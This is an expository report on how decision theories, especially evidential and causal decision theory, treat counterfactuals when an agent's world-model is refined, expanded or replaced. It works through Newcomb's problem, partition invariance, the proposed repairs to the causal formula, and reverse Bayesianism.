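# How decision theories handle counterfactuals when an agent's model of the world changes

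## Decision problems, world-models and three readings of "if I did this"

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between the acts open to it, given what it believes and wants. Most versions of the theory compare acts by what would result from them, but the agent will take only one of those acts. The comparison therefore relies on counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if the agent took a given act, whether or not it does. For example, a traveller who chooses to drive to a meeting has usually relied on a belief about what would happen if she took the train. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published 1978) likewise start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act he is considering, what would happen if he performed it.

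An agent cannot observe acts that do not take place, so it uses a model of the world to answer "what would happen if I did this?" It revises that model all the time as it learns facts, draws finer distinctions, notices possibilities it had missed, and occasionally gives up a whole way of describing things. Textbook treatments of rational choice mostly take the model as given. This section introduces the vocabulary needed to ask whether the agent's answers stay well defined when the model changes.

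### Options, states, outcomes and the model behind them

The options in a decision problem are the acts the agent takes itself to be choosing between. Since it does not know everything about its situation, it also distinguishes a number of states, or ways the world might be. The states form a partition: no two of them can hold together, and between them they cover every possibility the agent recognises. An option and a state together settle an outcome. The agent attaches a probability to each state, which is its degree of confidence (its credence) that the state holds, and a utility to each outcome, a number for how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an option is a weighted average:

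EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) · V(A and S)

Here A is an option, the sum runs over the states S, P(S if A) is the probability of S if the agent takes A, and V(A and S) is the utility of the outcome of taking A in state S. The standard rule is to take an option with the highest expected utility.

The words "if A" matter in that formula because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a similar case with numbers. A student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She values a pass without fun at 1, a fail without fun at −8, a pass with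 fun at 5 and a fail with fun at −2. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study, even though not studying has the higher value both when she passes and when she fails.

The agent's world-model consists of the states, the variables, the laws that connect them and the probabilities. Its ontology specifies what kinds of things and states there are. The student's world-model has a variable for studying, one for passing, a rule that links the two and a credence for each combination. It has no state in which the university cancels the exam, so she cannot assign that event even a low probability. Utilities are not part of the world-model, but they attach to outcomes as the model describes them, so an agent that changes its descriptions may have to work out again what it wants.

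### Newcomb's problem

Studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it, so the student doesn't have to decide which of the two matters. In 1969, Robert Nozick published a case, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which a choice is a sign of a good outcome but not a cause of it. An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor, who is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose, has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this and, for simplicity, values every dollar equally.

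| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that the agent should judge an option by the outcomes it expects on the supposition, treated as evidence, that it takes the option. The evidential theorist reads P(S if A) as the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is P(S and A) divided by P(A):

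V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A and S)

For one box this comes to 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. For two boxes it comes to 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and with these prizes it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an option by what it would cause, holding fixed everything outside the agent's influence. The agent's choice cannot change whether the money is in the opaque box. Let q be the agent's credence that it is. Taking one box is then worth q × 1,000,000. Taking both is worth q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000, which simplifies to q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

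Defenders of one-boxing point to the results: people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply, in a comparison from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that passengers in business class are richer than passengers in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both whatever she saw. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, accused the evidential theorist of "an irrational policy of managing the news". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causal theorists can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor looks, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once she has looked. The two sides still disagree after more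 than fifty years, but the question of changing models can be addressed without settling their dispute, because each side has to make sense of "if I took one box" in its own way.

### Conditioning, nearest worlds and interventions

On the evidential reading of "if I did A", the agent conditions on A. It adds A to its beliefs as though it had just learned that A is true, and adjusts its other beliefs to fit. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who took this as news would conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented their use, because we know that Hitler did not use them. Someone who asked instead what would have happened if the weapons programme had succeeded would conclude that he would probably have used them.

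Robert Stalnaker gave an account of the second kind of supposition in 1968. On his account, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the nearest possible world where A holds, meaning the one that differs least from the actual world. David Lewis's related account allows for several nearest worlds, so sometimes neither "C would be the case" nor "C would not be the case" is true.

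An intervention changes a causal model of the kind Judea Pearl popularized. Such a model has a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value or probability from its direct causes. To intervene on a variable A, one deletes the rule for A, sets A by hand, leaves every other rule alone and recomputes everything downstream of A. The causes of A keep the probabilities they had. Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories* describes a similar procedure in physical terms. One imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of action, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward.

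The nearest-world reading leaves the most open of the three, because people disagree about which similarities between worlds count. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) imagines two people discussing a jump from a height with no safety net below. One says that the other would die if he jumped. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net and he would live. Neither seems to say anything false, because the first speaker holds fixed the missing net while the second holds fixed his own caution.

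A small model shows how much the readings can differ. It extends an example from *Two-boxing is irrational*, in which a man known to be obsessive about his full eight hours of sleep can truly say that if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he goes to bed at ten on 20% of nights and at midnight on the others. The telephone rings at six on 10% of mornings, whatever his bedtime. He gets up at six if he went to bed at ten or if the telephone rings, and otherwise at eight. He is tired all day if he gets up at six after going to bed at midnight, and not otherwise. A housemate who was away overnight wonders how likely the man is to be tired today if he gets up at six.

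He gets up at six on 28% of days and is tired on 8% of days, all of which are days when he got up at six. Conditioning therefore gives a probability of 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29, that he is tired given that he gets up at six. Getting up at six is a good sign that he went to bed early.

The answer under the intervention reading is 0.80. On this reading, he is made to get up at six regardless of his habits, so the probabilities of his bedtimes stay the same, and he is tired if he went to bed at midnight.

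The nearest-world reading gives two answers, depending on what nearness means. If it means matching the past up to the moment he rises, the answer is again 0.80. It could instead mean matching his habits and whether the telephone rang. In that case, when he went to bed at midnight and no call came, the nearest world in which he rises at six is one in which he went to bed at ten and is fresh. He is tired only when a call followed a midnight bedtime, so the answer is 0.08.

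Philosophers call the last kind of reasoning backtracking, since it runs from the act back to its causes. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, finds the same pair of readings in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Someone who took both boxes and went home with $1,000 may think "if I had taken one, she would have foreseen it and I would have a million", or "if I had taken one, she would still have predicted two and I would have nothing". Only the second thought supports two-boxing. The user of a nearest-world account must therefore also decide what stays fixed before the account is a causal theory. *Two-boxing is irrational* opposes causal decision theory but grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need. Interventionists build that stipulation into the procedure, though philosophers dispute whether an agent's own choice is an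 intervention.

### The formulas of causal decision theory

Gibbard and Harper distinguished two quantities that an agent might maximise. One is the evidential V above, a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be. The other, U, is a measure of how effective the act would be:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

The expression A □→ O is the counterfactual "if the agent took A, outcome O would result", and the sum runs over outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000" each have probability q, the probability that the million is there. The figures for CDT follow from these probabilities.

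The formula requires a definite fact about which outcome each option would have. Gallow illustrates this with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The buyer is certain to lose $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, and both get probability zero. U is then zero, the same as for keeping one's money, so the formula wrongly makes the bet look permissible.

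Lewis avoided this with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its options, and the expected utility of an option is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

where V(A and K) is the value the agent expects given both A and K. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses. Under one, the opaque box is full, so one box would bring $1,000,000 and two would bring $1,001,000. Under the other it is empty, and the figures are $0 and $1,000. For the coin there is a single hypothesis, that buying the bet would bring an even chance of losing $99 or $100, and the bet is worth −$99.50. Lewis's states must be ones that the agent's choice does not affect, and the answer can depend on how finely the agent divides them.

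Lewis thus needed determinate chances, where Gibbard and Harper needed determinate outcomes. Howard Sobel and James Joyce assumed even less. They used imaging, a procedure that moves the probability of each possible world to the world, or spreads it over the worlds, that might have been actual had the agent taken A. Imaging produces both of the sleeper's figures, 0.80 and 0.08, under different ideas of nearness. Joyce went further than Lewis because he thought the facts can fail to make any assignment of chances reasonable. His example was the chance that, if you were to have one more child than you ever actually have, she would grow up to be a dentist.

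Lewis thought that causal theorists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this too ecumenical at the time. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, also sees a real division, because Lewis still conditions on the act inside each dependency hypothesis, and so keeps something of the evidential theorist's attitude, whereas imaging treats the act as a supposition from the start. In Lewis's favour, Gallow proves that the formulas coincide under certain assumptions, chiefly that each option has one determinate outcome, that the outcome settles everything the agent cares about, and that it consists of an act together with a state. Many everyday choices come close enough to meeting these assumptions. When the assumptions fail, the formulas can give different results, as they do in cases like Joyce's unborn dentist.

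### Hedden and Gallow on what the theory is about

McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, calls the version of CDT stated with counterfactuals its classic formulation. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that this version is a different theory from CDT proper, and a better one. If he is right, a study of counterfactuals in decision theory does not cover CDT itself.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken and don't care how. Somebody else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours as well, which takes some effort, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window itself. Hedden accepts that every existing form of CDT implies that you shouldn't throw. He objects that your throw would cause the result you want, which ought to count in favour of throwing on a theory on which acts were valued for the good they cause.

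Gallow replies by separating two causal notions. Token causation, which matters for blame, holds between particular events, such as a throw and a breakage. Causal influence, which matters for control, holds when how one chooses affects how things turn out. Your throw would cause the breakage without influencing whether the window breaks. The founders of CDT occasionally wrote as if they meant token causation, but they mostly wrote about influence and control. Lewis, for example, defined causal dependence using counterfactuals.

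Hedden also worries about acts that an agent values for their own sake. You can go for a walk or sit at home before dinner, you would enjoy the walk, and dinner will bring cake or jello whatever you do. The walk does not cause itself, so CDT might seem to ignore its value. Gallow works through the sum with Lewis's formula. Let a walk followed by cake be worth 4, a walk followed by jello 2, sitting at home followed by cake 2, and sitting at home followed by jello 0, with cake and jello equally likely. The walk comes to ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and sitting at home to ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The act is part of every outcome, so its value counts. (Hedden's remaining objection involves bets on whether the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe entail the agent's choice, and belongs with the problem of determinism.)

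Gallow has the stronger argument about the window and the walk, since the standard formulas already give the advice that Hedden wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Hedden's proposal as largely a matter of terminology, and this report uses "CDT" to include the counterfactual versions. One substantive disagreement remains. Hedden holds that where there is no fact about which outcome an option would have, there is often no fact about the chances either. Lewis assumed that there is always a fact about the chances, though, as Gallow notes, "not without misgivings".

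### Three tests for a well-defined counterfactual

The three fixed tests below help distinguish the different ways counterfactuals can break down. They were devised for this report and are not an established standard, but each is based on a difficulty that decision theorists have encountered.

A counterfactual passes the possibility test only if the option it concerns can be expressed in the model and is possible in the model. Suppose the housemate learns that the sleeper went to bed at midnight and that the telephone never rang. In her model he now cannot get up at six, so the conditional probability that he is tired if he does is undefined, because its denominator is zero. The intervention still gives an answer, because it overrides the rule that keeps him in bed. On Stalnaker's account, a counterfactual whose antecedent holds in no possible world is automatically true. If taking one box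 were impossible, "if I took one box, I would get a million" and "if I took one box, I would get nothing" would both be true, and neither could help anyone choose. Lewis saw that his own formula gives no value when the agent is certain that an option and a dependency hypothesis do not both hold. He replied, as Gallow records, that a rational agent never becomes quite that certain.

The determinacy test requires the model to fix a single value or probability distribution for the option's outcome. A fair coin toss passes because an even chance is a probability distribution. Joyce's example of the unborn dentist fails. The question of how the sleeper would feel also fails until someone chooses between the two standards of nearness.

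The stability test requires a verdict to stay the same when the same situation is described in more detail. EDT's verdict fails this test in a case from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. An agent values smoking without cancer at 1, neither at 0, both at −9 and cancer without smoking at −10. Its credence in cancer is 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it does not. EDT values smoking at −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining at −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so the agent should abstain. Evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence", which says that the gene works through a desire and that the agent can feel whether it has that desire. Once the description includes whether the agent has the desire, smoking gives no further evidence about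 the gene, so the two credences become equal and smoking comes out ahead by 1.

The verdict reverses only when the agent adds a variable for the desire and also enters whether it feels that desire. Adding the variable alone leaves the averages over people with and without the desire at 0.8 and 0.2. The coarse model's verdict depended on leaving out something the agent could have known. For the causal agent, smoking was better by 1 all along, whatever its credence in cancer.

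A counterfactual that passes all three tests can still be false, because the model can be wrong. The tests only check whether the agent has a usable answer.

### Learning and three larger changes

An agent can change its world-model in ways that differ greatly in how much of the old model they leave standing.

| Change | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Shifts its probabilities over the same states | A friend who watched the predictor fill the opaque box tells the agent so |
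| Refinement | Splits one state or variable into several | "The box is full" becomes "full of old notes" and "full of new notes" |
| Awareness growth | Comes to entertain possibilities that the earlier model did not contain | It strikes the agent for the first time that the notes might be counterfeit |
| Model replacement | Gives up one ontology for another that does not simply contain it | A chemist stops explaining fire by the release of phlogiston and explains it by oxygen |

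Ordinary learning can reverse a decision without damaging any counterfactual. An evidential agent that has seen the million in the box takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and the prediction gives it no further information. If the agent is about to see the contents, it expects to take both boxes, so it expects that the predictor has left the opaque box empty and values its prospects at $11,000. If it can avoid looking, it will take one box and values its prospects at $990,000. It would therefore pay $100,000 to remain ignorant, a consequence that Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982. The agent knows throughout what it thinks would happen on each option, and it passes all three tests, although many people find its willingness to pay for ignorance absurd.

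The larger changes to the model are harder to handle. In a refinement, the agent must divide an old probability among new states, and the old model may not determine how. In awareness growth, the agent has no old probability to divide. Before it thought of forgery, it had no credence about counterfeit notes, not even a low one. Replacement can remove the options themselves. A chemist who has adopted the oxygen theory and finds "drive the phlogiston out of this sample" in an old notebook can guess what his predecessor did with the furnace, but the new theory includes no such act for him to consider.

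## Describing the same states more finely

An agent can divide the same possibilities into states in different ways. Someone about to go out can divide the day's weather into rain and no rain, or into morning rain, later rain and no rain, or into days when the forecast is right and days when it is wrong. Switching between these partitions gives no new information about the weather, so it should not change whether to take an umbrella. If a rule recommends different acts under different partitions, it does not determine what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an act does not solve a decision problem merely by being best under some accurate description, because too many acts could then claim "the same credential".

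An act's expected utility is partition invariant if it is the same under every partition of states. A rule with this property passes the stability test, at least when the agent only changes how it divides the possibilities it already recognises.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Leonard Savage gave the classic version of expected utility theory in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his best-known example, you find five good eggs broken into a bowl for an omelette, with a sixth, unbroken egg beside it. You can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, and breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five.

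The omelette problem, with its two states and three acts, is a small world that leaves out a great deal. It treats "six-egg omelette" as a final consequence, though a guest may turn out to be allergic to eggs. In a grand world, the state and the chosen act together settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, points out that Savage's formula, which weights each consequence by the unconditional probability of its state, is sure to give correct values only in a grand world. However, nobody deliberates in a grand world. *Making decisions in large worlds* recalls Savage's use of the proverb "look before you leap", which is good advice only where the agent can foresee and weigh every eventuality. Savage hoped that some small worlds would reproduce the full decision in miniature, but he admitted that he could not state criteria for selecting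 them.

An agent can choose badly even within a sensible small world if it ignores its other affairs. According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility within a small world only if the gambles there are probabilistically independent of those in the agent's other small worlds. A farmer who decides about crop insurance without considering his shares in a grain merchant can make the wrong choice if the same drought would ruin both his crop and the merchant.

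### Newcomb's problem under two partitions

Newcomb's problem shows that the partition can change the recommended act as well as its value. If the agent divides the possibilities into "box full" and "box empty" and holds their probabilities fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, as before. The agent could instead divide the possibilities by whether the predictor is right.

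| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The agent's credence that the predictor is right is 0.99. With that figure held fixed, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. The prizes and the predictor are the same as before, but the formula now favours taking one box.

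According to the causal theorist, the agent has no influence over what is in the box but does influence whether the prediction is right. If the predictor expected one box, the agent makes her right by taking one and wrong by taking both. Holding 0.99 fixed across the two rows repeats the error of the student who held passing fixed while deciding whether to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy corrects the calculation by using the probability that the predictor would be right if the agent took each option. Let q again be the agent's credence that the box is full. The predictor would be right with probability q if the agent took one box, and with probability 1 − q if the agent took both. Taking one box is then worth q × 1,000,000. Taking both is worth (1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 1,001,000, which is again $1,000 more.

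An evidential theorist would reject the full/empty table instead. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents the whole dispute as a disagreement over which tables are adequate. Both sides agree that the states must be independent of the acts, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence. "The predictor is right" is probabilistically independent of the act, since she is right 99% of the time whatever people choose. "The box is full" is causally independent of the act, so each side can accuse the other of the student's mistake.

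Lewis noticed that a bad enough partition can give every act the same value. Suppose an agent divides the future into "all ends well", worth 10, and "all ends badly", worth 0, and gives each a fixed probability of one half. Every act is then worth 5.

### Jeffrey's result

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), avoided this problem. Let w range over possible worlds, each so specific that it settles everything the agent cares about. The evidential value of an act is

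V(A) = Σ P(w | A) · V(w)

and the value of the act together with a state S is

V(A and S) = Σ P(w | A and S) · V(w)

with both sums running over worlds. Now take any partition, weight V(A and S) by P(S | A), and add up over the states. A world w that lies in S contributes P(S | A) · P(w | A and S) · V(w). By the definition of conditional probability, the first two factors multiply to P(w | A). Each world lies in exactly one state, so the total is Σ P(w | A) · V(w), which is V(A) again. The partition has dropped out. (The agent skips any state that has zero probability given the act.)

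The proof relies on letting the weights vary with the act and on treating the value of a coarse outcome as an average over the finer outcomes it contains. Suppose the million is equally likely to be in old or new notes, and a bank will exchange the old notes for only $900,000. An agent that uses the single state "full" must value taking one box in that state at $950,000, which makes the option worth 0.99 × $950,000 = $940,500. An agent that splits the state gets the same total, 0.495 × $900,000 + 0.495 × $1,000,000 = $940,500.

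Joyce, a causal decision theorist, thinks every decision theory needs partition invariance, because people face only small-world decisions and need a rule that works for such decisions. He concedes that causal decision theory, as its defenders usually state it, lacks this property.

### Lewis's formula with a single cell

Lewis's formula, U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K), conditions on the act inside each cell K. If an agent's model does not divide the possibilities at all, K is the single cell containing every world, so P(K) is 1 and V(A and K) is V(A). The formula then reduces to EDT, which in Newcomb's problem values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. If the agent splits K into "full" and "empty", the same formula values taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one.

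This example is consistent with Lewis's theory, which allows only dependency hypotheses as cells. The undivided cell is not a dependency hypothesis, because it leaves open what each option would bring about. But an agent whose model is too coarse can apply Lewis's formula without realising that its cells don't qualify. It reasons evidentially within each cell, and only the divisions between cells make its reasoning causal. Extra cells don't help if they divide the possibilities in the wrong place. For example, an agent that splits K into "raining outside" and "dry outside" gets expected values of 990,000 and 11,000 in both cells.

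In the smoking case, a partial refinement may not change the advice. Within a cell, let p be the probability of cancer given smoking and p′ the probability given abstaining. With the same utilities as before, smoking is worth 1 − 10p and abstaining −10p′, so smoking leads by 1 − 10(p − p′). With one undivided cell, the gap p − p′ is 0.6 and abstaining leads by 5. Suppose several genes cause both the desire and the disease, and the agent's model includes some of them. If the average gap within its cells falls to 0.3, abstaining still leads by 2. Once the average gap is below 0.1, the advice switches to smoking. When the model includes every common cause, the gap disappears and smoking leads by 1. The agent cannot tell from these calculations alone whether it has refined its model far enough.

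### Repairs to the causal formula

Lewis guarded against this by requiring dependency hypotheses to be maximally specific. That rules out the undivided cell, but no limited agent has a list of such hypotheses, and a real smoker could not write down even one. Lewis can reply that an agent rarely needs the full list, since two cells are enough for Newcomb's problem. The agent also doesn't have to know which causal story is true. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, explains that an unsure agent can combine each story with the factors that matter if it holds. The smoker's cells might be "smoking causes cancer", "a gene causes it and I have the gene" and "a gene causes it and I lack the gene". He still needs causal knowledge to judge that no misleading correlation remains inside a cell.

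Brian Skyrms's K's are maximally specific descriptions of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and a separate partition covers what the agent can influence. Ellery Eells, a defender of EDT, objected that an agent would need a subtler understanding of "outside my influence" and "causally relevant" than a useful theory should require.

Armendt answered the objection in his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), and in the 1986 paper, by using the agent's preferences to identify good partitions. His condition is that the value the agent gives an act on the hypothesis K must stay the same when the agent also supposes that it performs the act. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is undecided and gives the box an even chance of being full. It values taking both at 501,000. That value falls to 11,000 if the agent supposes it will take both, because it then expects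 an empty box, and rises to 991,000 if it supposes it will take only one. The undivided cell therefore fails the test. "The box is full" passes, because taking both is then worth 1,001,000 whether or not the agent also supposes that it takes both. "The predictor is right" fails, because adding that supposition lowers the value from 501,000 to 1,000.

The condition works on these cases without mentioning causes. But it requires the agent to value taking both boxes under the hypothesis that it takes only one. For an evidential agent that conditions on the act, this value is undefined, since the two acts cannot both happen. An agent that answers 991,000 has already held the contents of the box fixed while varying its choice, so its preferences still contain the causal judgement that Eells complained of. Armendt thought that preferences often behave this way because of beliefs about causal connections,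 though he did not think they always must.

Howard Sobel began at the grand-world end. His basic formula uses whole worlds as states, and he then asked which coarser calculations would agree with it. Sobel (1991), in *Analyses Of Expected Utilities in A Causal Decision Theory*, describes two theorems. One uses the utility of an option in conjunction with a circumstance, and it holds only for certain partitions. The other uses the utility of an option given a circumstance, and it holds for all of them:

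U(A) = Σ P(S) · U(A given S)

In the right/wrong table, the conjunction "both boxes, and the predictor is right" is worth 1,000, but taking both boxes given that the predictor is right is worth 501,000. To calculate the second value, the undecided agent supposes that the predictor is right about whatever it will in fact do, which leaves the box an even chance of being full, and then works out what taking both would bring. Taking both is also worth 501,000 given that the predictor is wrong, and taking one box is worth 500,000 in either case. Both boxes therefore lead by 1,000 even in the partition that gave the wrong answer before. The theorem is less help to an agent that wants a partition in order to find out what its acts would bring about, since it must know this within each state before it can apply the formula.

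Joyce's repair keeps Jeffrey's equation and changes the probabilities that go into it. Let P^A be the agent's probabilities after imaging on A, that is, after shifting them to the nearest worlds where it does A. Joyce values an act as

U(A) = Σ P^A(S) · Σ P^A(w | S) · V(w)

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over worlds. P^A obeys the ordinary laws of probability, so Jeffrey's argument goes through unchanged and the partition drops out. With the single undivided cell, the formula now gives q × 1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 more for both. In Joyce's view, causal and evidential theorists disagree only about the kind of supposition under which an agent should assess its acts.

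This is the most useful repair for an agent with coarse states, because the agent need not certify its partition first. But the agent still needs P^A. Joyce holds that an agent's causal beliefs cannot be analysed into conditional probabilities about non-causal matters, so the agent cannot work out P^A from correlations alone. The worlds may also be too coarse. Suppose a model records which boxes the agent takes and how much money it gets, but not what was in the opaque box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Had it taken only the opaque box, it would have got nothing if the contents stay fixed, or $1 million if the predictor's accuracy stays fixed. The model gives no reason to treat either world as nearer, so the counterfactual fails the determinacy test, and regrouping those worlds into different states will not fix this.

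### Shaffer on incomplete states

Savage's omelette table assumes that a rotten egg ruins the bowl. Shaffer (2008) objects in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* that an agent may not know this. With his utilities and even odds on the egg, all three acts are worth 3.5. He then imagines a world in which a rotten egg makes a good six-egg omelette and six good eggs ruin one another. In that world, using the saucer is worth only 2.5, and the other two acts are worth 4. (Shaffer gives 3.5 for breaking the egg into the bowl, but his numbers average to 4. The error does not affect his point.) He concludes that "good" and "rotten" are incomplete states because they omit the causal laws that connect acts to outcomes. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* uses the term "option uncertainty" for cases where an agent cannot assign a unique consequence to every state, and classes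 them as incompatible with Savage's small worlds.

Savage's answer was that an agent who does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette should use four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition (good or bad) and the answer to that question (yes or no). Jeffrey generalized this method in 1977. A smoker who wonders whether he will reach 65 can replace the states "live" and "die" with "live either way", "live only if I smoke", "live only if I quit" and "die either way". Each act then has exactly one consequence in each state. Jeffrey argued that the expanded table gives the same expected utilities as the original, so the agent needs only statistics about smokers and quitters. Shaffer replies, drawing on Gibbard and Harper, that this equivalence requires the states to be independent of the acts. It also requires that for every act and outcome, either "if A, then O" or "if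 A, then not O" is true.

Applying the same method to Newcomb's problem supports Shaffer. One of the expanded states is "a million if I take one box, a thousand if I take both". An agent that gives this state a credence of about 0.98, and divides the rest to match the predictor's record, values taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000. A causal agent gives the state zero credence, because the box holds the same sum whichever option the agent takes. Neither listing the state nor knowing the statistics about past players settles how probable it is.

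Shaffer then argues that nobody has a coherent account of the probability of a counterfactual, and that both EDT and CDT therefore fail as models of deliberation in people and machines. He relies mainly on Lewis's proof that the probability of a conditional cannot always equal the corresponding conditional probability, except in trivial languages. This conclusion is too strong. Causal theorists already deny the equality, since in Newcomb's problem the probability of getting the million given that the agent takes one box is 0.99, while the probability of the corresponding counterfactual is q. Shaffer rejects Lewis's theory because it uses imaging, but Lewis's formula needs only credences in dependency hypotheses and conditional probabilities within them.

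Complete states are still a heavy demand on a limited agent. With two acts and two possible outcomes for each, there are four expanded states. With ten acts and ten possible outcomes for each, there are ten billion.

### When refinement changes the probabilities

Jeffrey's result compares different partitions under a single probability function. An agent that adds a variable to its model needs a new function, defined over finer possibilities than the old one. Every evidential value stays the same if the old probabilities are averages of the new ones, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to keep the old probabilities.

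Suppose that the predictor is always right about 98% of people but right only half the time about the other 2%, who tend to change their minds at the last moment. Her overall accuracy is still 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. An evidential agent that adds this distinction to its model, and gives itself a 2% chance of being a mind-changer, still values one box at 990,000 and both at 11,000. But most people have some idea whether they are mind-changers. An agent that recognises itself as one expects the predictor to be right about it only 50% of the time. One box is then worth 500,000 and both are worth 501,000, so it takes both. The agent has observed nothing new since it used the coarser model. It already knew its own habits, but that model did not connect them to the predictor's accuracy.

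Joyce's invariance has the same limit, because it holds only for a fixed P^A. Suppose a causal agent splits "the box is full" into "full, and beyond the predictor's reach" and "full, but she will empty it by remote control if I reach for both". In this finer model, taking both boxes could lose the agent money in a way the coarser model left out. If the box has an even chance of being full, CDT recommends taking only one if the agent's credence that a full box is rigged this way exceeds 0.2%.

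## Becoming aware of new possibilities

When an agent first realises that the notes in the box might be counterfeit, it needs a credence in forgery, revised credences in everything else, and a view of what each option would bring about if the notes are fake. It cannot get its credence in forgery by dividing up an old probability, as it could in a refinement.

### Why the usual rule for learning does not apply

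Bayesians, who represent an agent's beliefs by probabilities, hold that it should learn by conditionalization. When it learns E, its new credence in any proposition B should equal its old credence in B given E:

P_new(B) = P(B | E)

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives the example of a friend, Jan, whose politics you classify as liberal, centrist or conservative, with credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. If you learn that she is not conservative, the first two credences rise to 3/5 and 2/5. Suppose instead that you acquire the concept of a leftist. The formula requires your old credence that Jan is a leftist, and you had none. Having no credence differs from having a credence of zero, which conditionalization would keep at zero forever. You have also learned nothing about Jan, so you have no new evidence E to condition on.

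Bayesian learning only removes possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2010) object in *Reverse Bayesianism* that people also become aware of new ones. Before his voyage, Columbus could have listed sinking, turning back and reaching India as possible results, but not discovering a continent.

Becoming aware of something new can divide the possibilities you had already considered or add to them. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives an example in which you are wondering whether to visit a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. You assume that the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If you realise that the language may be hard or easy to follow, each of your four possibilities splits in two, which philosophers call a refinement. If you realise that the film may be a drama, you add possibilities that are incompatible with all four,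 which they call an expansion.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø, who are economists, propose that the agent should take probability from its old possibilities in proportion and give it to the new ones. They call the rule reverse Bayesianism. In Steele and Stefánsson's formulation, if A and B are incompatible basic propositions that both had positive credence, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

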